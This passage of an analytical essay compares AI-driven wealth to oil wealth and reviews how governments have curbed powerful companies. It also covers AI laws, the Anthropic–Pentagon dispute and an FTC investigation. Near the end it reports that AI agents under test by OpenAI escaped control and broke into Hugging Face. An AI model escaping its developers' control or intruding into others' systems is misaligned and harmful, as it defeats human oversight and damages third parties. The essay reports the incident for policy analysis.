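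The dividend has survived politically, but the state has often paid less than its formula requires. In an advisory vote in 1999, 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government services. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature decides the amount, regardless of the formula. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the legislature kept paying less than the formula required. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, when that sum bought more than three times as much. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but the dividend competes with schools and roads for the same money.

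Oman had no comparable institutions when it became rich. Sultan Qaboos, who took power in 1970, ruled without a parliament that could remove him, but he spent heavily on public services. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, another autocracy with about as much resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained in abject poverty.

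Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences mainly to rulers' fear of revolt. Qaboos faced an armed rebellion in southern Oman until the mid-1970s. When protests broke out in 2011, he promised 50,000 government jobs and a monthly payment for the unemployed. Omanis' lives improved greatly, but they still had no control over the government.

Two other Gulf monarchies, Kuwait and Qatar, provide a more direct example of lost leverage. Their rulers had depended on local merchants for money. Ross cites research by the political scientist Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the rulers less accountable to the merchants. The merchants did not become poor, but the rulers could now pay for the state without them.

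Institutions that predate the windfall probably explain much of why Norwegians and Alaskans kept a say in government while Omanis never gained one. But they don't explain why Oman shared its wealth and Equatorial Guinea did not, and they don't guarantee that democracy will last. Venezuela had held competitive elections for 40 years when Hugo Chávez became president in 1999, and he and his successor then dismantled most checks on their power. Democracy is especially easy to sustain in Alaska, because no governor there could cancel elections without facing the federal courts.

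### People who have power without working

People can keep political influence after they stop working, as pensioners have in the United States. In the 2024 US election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 or over voted, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. In 2005, President George W. Bush proposed partly privatising the public pension system. Pensioners' groups campaigned against the plan, and neither house of Congress voted on it, although his party controlled both. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argued that the pension system itself had made older Americans more politically active by giving them a benefit to defend. Payments to people replaced by AI might create a similar group of voters.

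Pensioners have many allies who still work. Most workers expect to retire, and some would have to support their parents if the state did not. A government that cut pensions would therefore anger people whose labour it needs. If almost nobody worked, there would be far more voters without jobs, but they would have few working allies.

Legal rights also do not depend on what someone produces. A woman who has never been able to work can vote, sue her landlord and expect the police to come when she calls. Judges and officials usually follow the law because they believe in it, or because their colleagues would be appalled if they did not. These habits could long outlast the economic conditions that helped create them.

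President Yoon Suk Yeol tested the loyalty of South Korea's soldiers in December 2024, when he declared martial law and soldiers entered the parliament building. Within hours, legislators still met and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order.

That case supports the view that officials' loyalty can protect democracy even when the economy is not at stake. But the protection depended on people who could hesitate to follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues stress that soldiers and police have always been able to refuse orders, and that a government cannot badly mistreat the communities they come from. Automated forces would have no family or community ties to make them refuse.

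### Could the power to disrupt replace the power to strike?

Trammell and Patel think a society could keep democratic control of the state even after human labour had become comparatively useless. They argue that real power can come from being needed for production or from being able to cause destruction. AI may give more people the power to destroy, for example by making it easier to create a dangerous virus. They do not recommend threatening destruction, but they argue that a society could deliberately give people enough power to demand a say in its laws, much as people whose jobs no longer keep them fit can go to the gym.

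The ability to destroy would be a poor substitute for the ability to strike. A union can stop work for a day, negotiate and return, but nobody can recall a virus once it has been released. A strike also needs broad support, while one fanatic might carry out an attack that nearly everyone opposes. Governments would have good reason to take this destructive power away from people, and most citizens would probably want them to.

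Peaceful disruption, such as filling a capital's streets or blocking roads to a data centre, is a more promising source of leverage. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let governments predict unrest and stop it before it grows. Drago and Laine add that cheap, effective drones could make an armed uprising hopeless. They doubt that fear of revolt would protect people as it did in Oman, since a ruler who became generous under threat could return to repression once the threat passed. Trammell and Patel also accept that a robotic army would make revolts easier to suppress.

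The order in which jobs disappear matters a great deal. If AI replaced most office workers while armies and police forces still consisted of people, the unemployed could no longer strike, but a government would still need human soldiers to suppress them. If governments automated their security forces first, workers could still stop production for a while. The danger is greatest once governments need neither human workers nor human soldiers.

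### Where the oil comparison breaks down

Oil changed how governments paid their bills, but it never made most of a country's people unnecessary, because oil states still needed teachers, builders and soldiers. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up about nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work. The economies would stop without these workers, yet they cannot vote, and the government can deport them for going on strike. Citizens are much less necessary to production but are treated far better. This shows that being needed is not enough to give people power, and that people can live well even when their work is not needed. AI could replace both groups, along with many of the officials and soldiers who keep the rulers in office.

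AI wealth could also arrive much faster than oil wealth usually does. Norway found oil in 1969, created its fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996, so it had more than 25 years to decide what to do with the money. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026. Oil wealth has sometimes grown suddenly too, as when the price quadrupled within months in 1973 and 1974, but people in oil-producing countries did not lose their jobs as a result. Drago and Laine point out that oil also eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to educate their people and develop other industries. AI would keep improving, so a government would have less reason to prepare for life without it.

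The most important difference between oil and AI companies is ownership. Studies of oil after the 1970s mainly measure what happens when governments control the money, whereas AI profits go first to private companies, as most oil profits outside the West did before the nationalisations. A government that doesn't control the profits has less money to buy loyalty or pay for repression, but it may also have less power over the companies. When Iran nationalised the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, Britain organised a boycott of Iranian oil, and two years later Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. But by the mid-1970s, governments across the oil-producing world had taken over foreign companies' assets and kept them.

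## How have governments curbed very powerful companies in the past?

The oil nationalisations worked partly because the wells lay inside the countries that seized them. Governments have also restrained powerful companies without taking their property, through lawsuits, new laws and conditions on loans. In the best-known cases they succeeded, but it often took decades, and by then rivals or new technology had usually begun to weaken the company.

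### The East India Company

The East India Company came much closer to escaping control than any AI company has. English merchants founded it in 1600 to trade with Asia. It defeated Indian rulers at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. It eventually accounted for half of Britain's trade, according to a Lowy Institute review of a book by the historian William Dalrymple. Gautam Mukunda writes in a Bloomberg column that it minted coins, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's.

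The East India Company's influence over Parliament came from its money. The company claimed that it, not the Crown, owned Bengal's tax revenue, although the government had spent heavily on protecting the company's conquests. Parliament agreed, but nearly a quarter of the members who voted owned shares in the company, as Dalrymple points out in Open's *The First Predator*. Men who had made fortunes in India also bought themselves seats in Parliament. Mukunda writes that the company raised taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people.

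The British Parliament got a chance to curb the East India Company when the company ran out of money in 1772. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*, the government lent the company money the next year, and in return the company accepted the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories. The company continued to govern them in exchange for paying the government £40,000 every two years. An act of 1784 created a Board of Control, whose six government appointees monitored and directed the company's policies. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether in 1833. Many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the Crown took over its territory and army the following year.

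The first important limits on the East India Company came eight years after it gained Bengal's taxes, and its rule lasted 93 years. Members of Parliament who owned shares in the company could not prevent regulation once it needed a rescue. But few Britons could vote at the time, and Indians had no say in Parliament. The case shows that a state can regain power over a company without the public gaining power over either.

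### The American railroads

Railroads were the largest American companies of the late nineteenth century. In the early 1890s, according to the historian Alfred Chandler's *The Visible Hand* (1977), the Pennsylvania Railroad employed more than 110,000 people, nearly three times as many as the US armed forces, and its revenue was about a third of the federal government's. Nvidia's revenue is now about 9% of the federal government's.

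The railroads gave free travel to legislators, judges and journalists, and sometimes paid bribes. In 1872 a newspaper revealed that Crédit Mobilier, a construction company tied to the Union Pacific railroad, had sold shares cheaply to members of Congress. Farmers who resented high freight charges persuaded several states to regulate those charges in the 1870s. Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, but the Supreme Court decided ten years later that the commission had no power to set charges. Congress gave it that power in 1906, about 35 years after the first state laws.

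Voters were largely responsible for curbing the Southern Pacific railroad, which had dominated California politics for decades. Hiram Johnson won the governorship in 1910 by promising to end its influence. The next year, Californians gave themselves the power to propose laws, reject laws and remove officials by direct vote. Later, lorries and cars took away much of the railroads' business.

### Standard Oil

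John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and by about 1880 it refined roughly 90% of American oil. Railroads gave it secret discounts because it shipped so much oil, which left its competitors paying more per barrel. The journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd suggested in 1881 that the company had great influence over Pennsylvania's legislature. Letters published in 1908 showed that Standard Oil had paid tens of thousands of dollars to Joseph Foraker, a senator from Ohio.

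Congress passed the Sherman Act, which outlaws monopolisation, in 1890, but the government seldom used it against large companies at first. In 1892, Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the wider group. The owners responded by reorganising the business in New Jersey, where company law was looser. Public anger grew after the journalist Ida Tarbell published an investigation of Standard's methods between 1902 and 1904. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the company into 34 parts, about three decades after it had gained control of the industry. By 1911, rivals using oil from new fields in Texas and elsewhere had cut Standard's share of refining to around two-thirds.

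The break-up did not bring prices down quickly. Kerosene had already become much cheaper while Standard dominated the industry, partly because its large refineries were efficient. After 1911 the new companies mostly kept to their old sales territories. Gasoline prices rose steeply in 1915. Two years later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition agency, reported that the Standard companies still barely competed with one another, partly because they had the same shareholders. But Americans were also buying many more cars, so prices might have risen anyway. The companies competed more in later decades as they moved into one another's territories.

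John D. Rockefeller became much richer after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Each shareholder received a stake in all the new companies, and investors soon valued the parts at far more than they had valued the whole. Ron Chernow's biography *Titan* (1998) estimates that Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million in 1911 to $900 million in 1913. A break-up may therefore do little about the political influence of a company's owners, even if it works well for customers. Taxes address that influence more directly. In 1913 the states ratified a constitutional amendment allowing a federal income tax, and the top rate rose from 7% that year to 77% in 1918, during the First World War.

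### AT&T

By the early 1980s AT&T ran most of the American telephone network and employed about a million people, roughly one in a hundred American workers. It had less need than Standard Oil to buy politicians, because the government depended on its network for military communications.

That dependence protected AT&T for years. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate the company from its equipment manufacturer, Western Electric. The Defense Department lobbied for a softer outcome, and the 1956 settlement left the company whole but required it to license its patents and stay out of most other industries. The Justice Department sued again in 1974. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged it in 1981 to drop the case, citing national security, but this time it refused. AT&T agreed to a break-up in January 1982 and handed its local telephone service to seven regional companies two years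 later.

MCI, a rival with new technology, helped make the break-up of AT&T possible. It carried long-distance calls by microwave radio, so it did not need a cable along the whole route. MCI accused AT&T of obstructing its connections to local networks, and its success weakened the claim that long-distance service was a natural monopoly. Long-distance prices fell after the break-up, but many customers paid more for local service, which long-distance callers had subsidised.

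The break-up of AT&T came just over nine years after the second lawsuit and 35 years after the first. The result was not permanent, since one of the regional companies bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

The break-up of AT&T is an encouraging precedent for governments that come to rely on an AI company, because officials pursued it even though their own defence department considered the company an essential supplier. But the telephone lines kept working throughout, and the engineers who understood them moved to the new companies. Breaking up an AI company would be riskier if its system might stop working as a result and nobody outside the company could repair it.

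### Ant Group and China's technology firms

China restrained Ant Group within days. Ant, founded by Jack Ma, ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users. In November 2020 it was about to raise at least $34 billion from investors, at a valuation of more than $300 billion. It also arranged loans for about 500 million people. Banks supplied nearly all the money for these loans and bore most of the risk, so financial regulators had good reason to be concerned. Ant's importance to banks and shoppers gave it some influence, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that its investors included people with ties to powerful political families.

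None of this helped Ant when the leadership turned against it. Ma criticised the regulators in a speech on 24 October 2020, and the authorities halted Ant's share sale ten days later. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba, the online retailer that Ma had co-founded, $2.8 billion. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. The main campaign ended that July, 32 months after the sale was halted, when regulators fined Ant nearly $1 billion.

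The campaign spread to ride-hailing, video games and private tutoring, and Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. A 2023 share buyback valued Ant at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of what it had expected in 2020. Some of that fall reflected sensible limits on risky lending and a weaker Chinese economy. President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025, which investors took as a sign that the government wanted their support again.

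Ant's fate suggests that wealth alone doesn't enable a company to defy a determined state. But Ma disappeared from public view for nearly three months, and no independent court or newspaper in China could establish whether the regulators were protecting borrowers or punishing a critic. The government could act quickly because nobody could stop it, and it could treat a journalist or an opposition politician the same way.

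### Google and Meta

Google handles about 90% of American web searches, and more than 3 billion people use Meta's apps every day. Politicians and newspapers rely on both companies to reach the public, but neither company has nearly as much influence over a legislature as the East India Company had. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly lobbied President Trump for a settlement before the company's 2025 competition trial, but the trial went ahead.

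The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, accusing it of protecting its search monopoly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. In September 2025, he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data and results with rivals, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default positions. He was cautious partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

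Google appealed in January 2026. Federal and state governments want a tougher remedy. The states warned that Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, more than six years after the original lawsuit (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

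Google has avoided a break-up in a second case, about the technology websites use to sell advertising. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order the sale of two of Google's advertising businesses, although she accepted most of the government's proposed restrictions on how Google runs them. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* also describes a European case about advertising contracts that Google used between 2006 and 2016. The European Commission fined Google €1.49 billion in 2019, equal to about 29 hours of Alphabet's revenue at its latest rate. A court annulled the fine in 2024, and in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended sending the case back to be reconsidered. The courts still have not settled whether Google must pay, twenty years after the conduct began.

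The FTC has had less success against Meta. According to Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*, regulators did not oppose Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC sued in 2020 to reverse them, arguing that Meta had bought its most dangerous competitors. Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that Meta had no monopoly, because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. Gulf News' *Monopoly case* reports evidence that Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on friends' posts. They mostly watched short videos from strangers, much as they do on TikTok.

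The FTC appealed in January 2026, and a senior official complained that Boasberg had considered only Meta's position at the time of the trial. That approach is a serious problem for competition law in a fast-moving industry, because a company could earn monopoly profits for most of a decade and still win in court if a new rival arrived before the trial. But if Boasberg judged the market correctly, competition was already restraining Meta by then, and a break-up would have addressed a problem that no longer existed.

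### How long the remedies took

The table counts from the government's first serious move against each company, which usually came well after the company had become powerful.

| Company | First serious move | Decisive limit | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 1773 act | Crown takes over, 1858 | 85 |
| US railroads | federal commission, 1887 | power to set charges, 1906 | 19 |
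| Standard Oil | Sherman Act, 1890 | break-up, 1911 | 21 |
| AT&T | first lawsuit, 1949 | break-up, 1984 | 35 |
| Ant Group | halted share sale, 2020 | Ma gives up control, 2023 | about 2 |
| Google (search) | lawsuit, 2020 | none yet: 2025 remedy under appeal | more than 6 so far |
| Meta | lawsuit, 2020 | none: FTC lost in 2025 and appealed | more than 5 so far |

Some of these choices are debatable. The act of 1784 already gave ministers considerable control over the East India Company, and ending the count there would shorten its case to 11 years. But Standard Oil's lawsuit alone took four and a half years, longer than the about three years Anthropic took to go from $41 million in yearly revenue to a run rate of $81 billion.

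Democracies can act faster in an emergency. President Woodrow Wilson took over the American railroads in December 1917, less than nine months after the United States entered the First World War, because traffic jams were delaying military supplies. The government returned them to their owners in 1920. President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. Courts can protect a company from the government as well as break it up, and companies will use them both for protection and to delay government action.

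### Concentration rose anyway

A century of competition law did not stop the largest American corporations from growing relative to the rest. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, used tax statistics to show that the top 1% of corporations increased their share of all corporate assets from 70% in 1931 to 97% in 2018. The share held by the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%.

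Concentration rose mostly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mostly afterwards in services, retail and wholesale. In manufacturing, the 100 largest firms held about 20% of assets in 1909 and more than 50% by the 1970s. This rise continued through the decades after the Standard Oil break-up, when American competition law was at times much stricter than it is now. That suggests economies of scale, or some other lasting force, mattered more than any single court case.

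These numbers cover far more companies than the handful in the AI industry. The United States had 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 0.1% grew from about 460 companies to about 5,800. Kwon and colleagues found that the share of a fixed number of firms, the top 5,000, followed a similar path, but they note that studies of only the 20 or so largest companies tend to find weaker trends. They also do not claim that companies gained more power over prices. A national chain can replace hundreds of local shops and still compete fiercely with another chain in every town. American corporate profits show no long-term rise as a share of sales.

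The data are consistent with competition law having had limited success. It stopped particular companies from dominating oil or telephones indefinitely, but it did not keep business small. To prevent large companies from gaining political influence, a government would also need other tools, such as taxes, limits on political spending or public ownership.

### Courts, rivals and new technology

Courts can get too much credit for curbing powerful companies, because a ruling is easier to date than a gradual loss of customers. Standard Oil was already losing market share before its court-ordered breakup in 1911, and MCI was already competing with AT&T before AT&T was broken up in 1984.

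U.S. Steel and IBM both lost their dominance without being broken up. U.S. Steel made about two-thirds of American steel when it was formed in 1901. The Supreme Court refused to break it up in 1920, but its share kept falling, to about a third by the middle of the century. The Justice Department sued IBM, then the dominant computer maker, in 1969 and dropped the case 13 years later, the same day it announced the AT&T settlement. IBM lost its dominance over the following decade as personal computers spread. The lawsuit may have helped by making IBM more cautious towards smaller competitors, but no court ordered it to change.

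New technology weakened all these companies by letting rivals reach customers in a different way. This is less reassuring with AI, because the most capable AI systems might invent the next technology. A company that owned them could then develop the replacement for its own product before anyone else.

Scandal helped when it gave politicians a reason to act. Tarbell's articles turned complaints from rival refiners into a national issue, and Crédit Mobilier damaged the reputation of the railroads' allies in Congress. But action was usually slow. Fourteen years passed between Crédit Mobilier and the law that created the federal railroad commission, and nearly a decade between Tarbell's first article and the break-up of Standard Oil.

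No company in these cases could have survived a complete break with its home government. Governments could use force to carry out court orders. Rockefeller had no army, so he could not have kept his refineries if he had ignored the Supreme Court. The East India Company did have an army, but it depended on the British navy, on trade with Britain and, in 1773, on a government loan.

### The companies that governments did not stop

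Famous cases give a biased picture of how often governments curb powerful companies, because the companies they curbed are more likely to be remembered. A company that quietly got its way for 50 years may never have prompted a memorable lawsuit or act of Parliament.

The United Fruit Company is a partial exception. It was the largest landowner in Guatemala and controlled the country's main railway and port. In 1952 President Jacobo Árbenz began to redistribute unused land, including the company's. Two years later, the US Central Intelligence Agency organised a coup that removed him, and the new government returned the land. Historians disagree about how much the company's lobbying mattered compared with American officials' fear of communism. Within days of Árbenz's resignation, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, and in 1958 the company agreed to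 give up part of its business. The company remained subject to American law, but Guatemala's elected government could not control it. Countries without leading AI companies could be in a similar position.

The bias also works the other way. Many companies that once seemed unstoppable declined without any government acting, and people have forgotten them too. A fairer test is to choose the companies first and then check what happened to all of them. In 1998 the economic historian Leslie Hannah did this for the world's 100 largest industrial companies of 1912, and only 19 were still among the largest 100 in 1995. Few large companies have therefore stayed on top for a century, although several decades is long enough to do lasting damage to a democracy. Hannah also measured size rather than political power, and it is hard to rank companies by how often a government gave in to them.

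### Which limits needed people?

Several of these limits worked because companies depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. The clearest example is the rebellion of 1857, when the East India Company's soldiers turned their weapons on it. In 1766, about 200 of the company's British officers agreed to resign together over a cut in their allowances, and Robert Clive, the governor of Bengal, had to send to Madras for replacements. A company with automated weapons would not face the risk of soldiers rebelling or officers resigning.

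Workers could also put pressure on the railroads, but their success was less consistent because it depended on which side the government took. When American railway workers across much of the country stopped work in 1894, the government sent soldiers to help break the strike. But when railway unions threatened a national strike in 1916, within a week Congress gave their members an eight-hour day.

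Witnesses mattered more to the case against Standard Oil. Tarbell received some of her best evidence through an office boy whose job was to burn company papers. He noticed the name of his Sunday school teacher, an independent oil refiner, on records of competitors' shipments that railway staff had passed to Standard. He saved the papers and gave them to the teacher. The letters that ended Senator Foraker's career also came from junior employees, who had taken them from an executive's office. If AI systems had done the filing, the company could have had them delete the papers without any person reading them.

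Automation could also leave better evidence. AI systems can keep a complete record of their instructions, and a judge could order a company to hand it over. But this works only if the company has to keep the record and outsiders can tell whether it is genuine. Google automatically deleted chats in which employees discussed business, and Judge Mehta criticised the company for failing to preserve them.

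Rival companies and new technology could still limit an AI company that had hardly any employees. Elections and courts could too, as long as officials could enforce their decisions, which requires somebody who understands the business. In the Google case, a committee of technical experts oversees the data sharing. Koenig (2026) reported in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* that the committee told Mehta in November 2026 that Google could safely supply search results to AI companies. Human experts can still check what a search engine does. If they could no longer follow the work of a company's AI, the court would need help from other AI systems, supplied by somebody other than that company.

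## Are governments keeping pace with AI companies now?

Legislators began regulating AI much earlier in its history than they did with railroads or oil. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But AI companies are growing much faster than the railroads did, so a law can fall behind in the two or three years it takes to write and apply.

### The speed of companies and the speed of laws

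METR, a research organisation, tests AI models by measuring how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. That time was about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute, which counts only tasks that models complete 80% of the time, estimates that the length of such tasks doubles about every four months.

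Revenue has grown at a similar pace. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $81 billion by the end of October 2026, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

The table shows how long several AI laws took to go from proposal to duty.

| Law | Proposed | Duties begin | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on frontier AI developers | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
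| New York's RAISE Act, on frontier AI developers | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois's HB 3773, on employers' use of AI | February 2023 | January 2026 | 34 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | 51 (63 for fines) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 (August 2028 for AI built into products) | 79 (87 for products) |

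If the length of tasks doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in the year that California took and about 45-fold in New York's 22 months. But California took 23 months if we count from the introduction of an earlier, stricter bill, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

The EU's original proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Legislators added them during negotiations. The rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In 2025 a group of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The delay became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

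Slow lawmaking weakens some rules more than others. A duty to report accidents applies to next year's models as well as this year's, but a fixed fine deters companies less as they grow. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in every six and a half minutes at its October run rate. The EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model 3% of its worldwide revenue, but it uses the previous year's revenue. For Anthropic that would be 3% of $4.59 billion, or $138 million, about 15 hours of revenue at the October rate.

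These laws mostly deal with accidents, misuse and discrimination. A company could obey all of them and still become rich enough to dominate politics.

### What governments can do without new laws

Governments already have many ways to put pressure on AI companies, and they have used all the ones below since 2022.

| Lever | Example |
|---|---|
| Procurement | The US Defense Department began removing Anthropic's models from its systems in 2026. |
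| Export controls | In April 2025 the United States required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on them. |
| Permits and power | Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin from about 2022. |
| Market access | Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, until OpenAI gave users more information and control over their data. |
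| Investigations | The FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, and Australia's parliament held a hearing on OpenAI's breach of a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. |
| Fines | The European Commission fined the social network X, then owned by xAI, €120 million in December 2025. |
| Criminal law | French prosecutors searched X's Paris office in February 2026 and summoned Elon Musk for questioning. |

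Governments can coerce AI companies more easily than the portability of their software suggests. A trained model is a set of files that someone could copy to another country within hours or days. But to serve it to millions of customers, the company needs data centres, and SpaceX, for example, could not hide its AI data centres or move them quickly. Nearly all the best chips come from a few suppliers, and the US government can decide which countries receive them. Engineers may be reluctant to leave their homes and families. Courts can jail executives who defy their orders and freeze a company's bank accounts.

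This leverage belongs mostly to the countries where the buildings, chips and staff are. Italy could keep OpenAI out of its market, but it could not have closed a data centre in Texas. Officials may also hesitate to use their leverage when they want a company's investment. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines for about a year before the county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. If AI replaces a company's engineers, the government will also have fewer people to question or prosecute.

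### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The harshest use of these powers against an American AI company started with a contract worth up to $200 million, which Anthropic signed with the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) in July 2025. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

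On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would exclude it from military work as a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

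The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to the military. Several agencies cut off access the same day. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

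Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that most of them were illegal. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them publicly, violating its right to free speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The evidence included a 4 March email in which Emil Michael, a senior defence official, told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, even though Michael had just written the memo that justified calling Anthropic a security risk.

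The government did better in Washington. On 8 April the appeals court there refused to suspend the department's exclusion under the second law. According to Clearinghouse's *Case*, a summary of the lawsuit, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against interfering with military supplies during a war. They ruled for the department by two to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well, but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks that the military considered necessary and allowed by the contract.

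The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin had relied partly on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The judges in Washington were more concerned with what the company might build into a model beforehand. They also said they did not dispute Lin's conclusions, because the law they were applying did not require Anthropic to have a bad motive.

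Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

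Neither side has given way completely. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and is still excluded from Pentagon work. The government's wider boycott is no longer in force, so other federal agencies may use Claude. Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast, but Lin's order stopped the boycott early, so it is impossible to know how much a lasting one would have cost the company.

The dispute is strong evidence that a leading AI company has not outgrown the US government, since two social media posts threatened billions of dollars of its revenue. It also shows how quickly the government can come to want such a company's products. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump's order. Amodei was discussing the model with White House officials ten days later, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it around the same time.

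It is harder to say which side's position better served democratic control. Hegseth argued that elected leaders, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the military fights. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. Congress could have settled the question by passing a law on military AI and domestic surveillance, but it left the matter to a minister, a chief executive and the courts.

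### The FTC's investigation

The FTC's investigation followed several incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control during tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The FTC wants documents about the incidents and the companies' safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and it plans to make senior executives testify. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same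 day, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

The FTC has found no wrongdoing so far and has not required either company to change anything. It relies mainly on a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which usually does not allow it to fine a company for a first violation. It can obtain an order that the company must obey for many years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. At that pace, a penalty for the events of 2026 would come in the mid-2030s.

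The investigation could still be useful much sooner, because the companies must hand over documents whether or not the FTC goes to court. Officials could learn how often incidents happen and what executives knew about them. But the FTC is investigating whether the companies misled or harmed their customers, not whether they have too much power.

### A voluntary accord and an unenforceable duty

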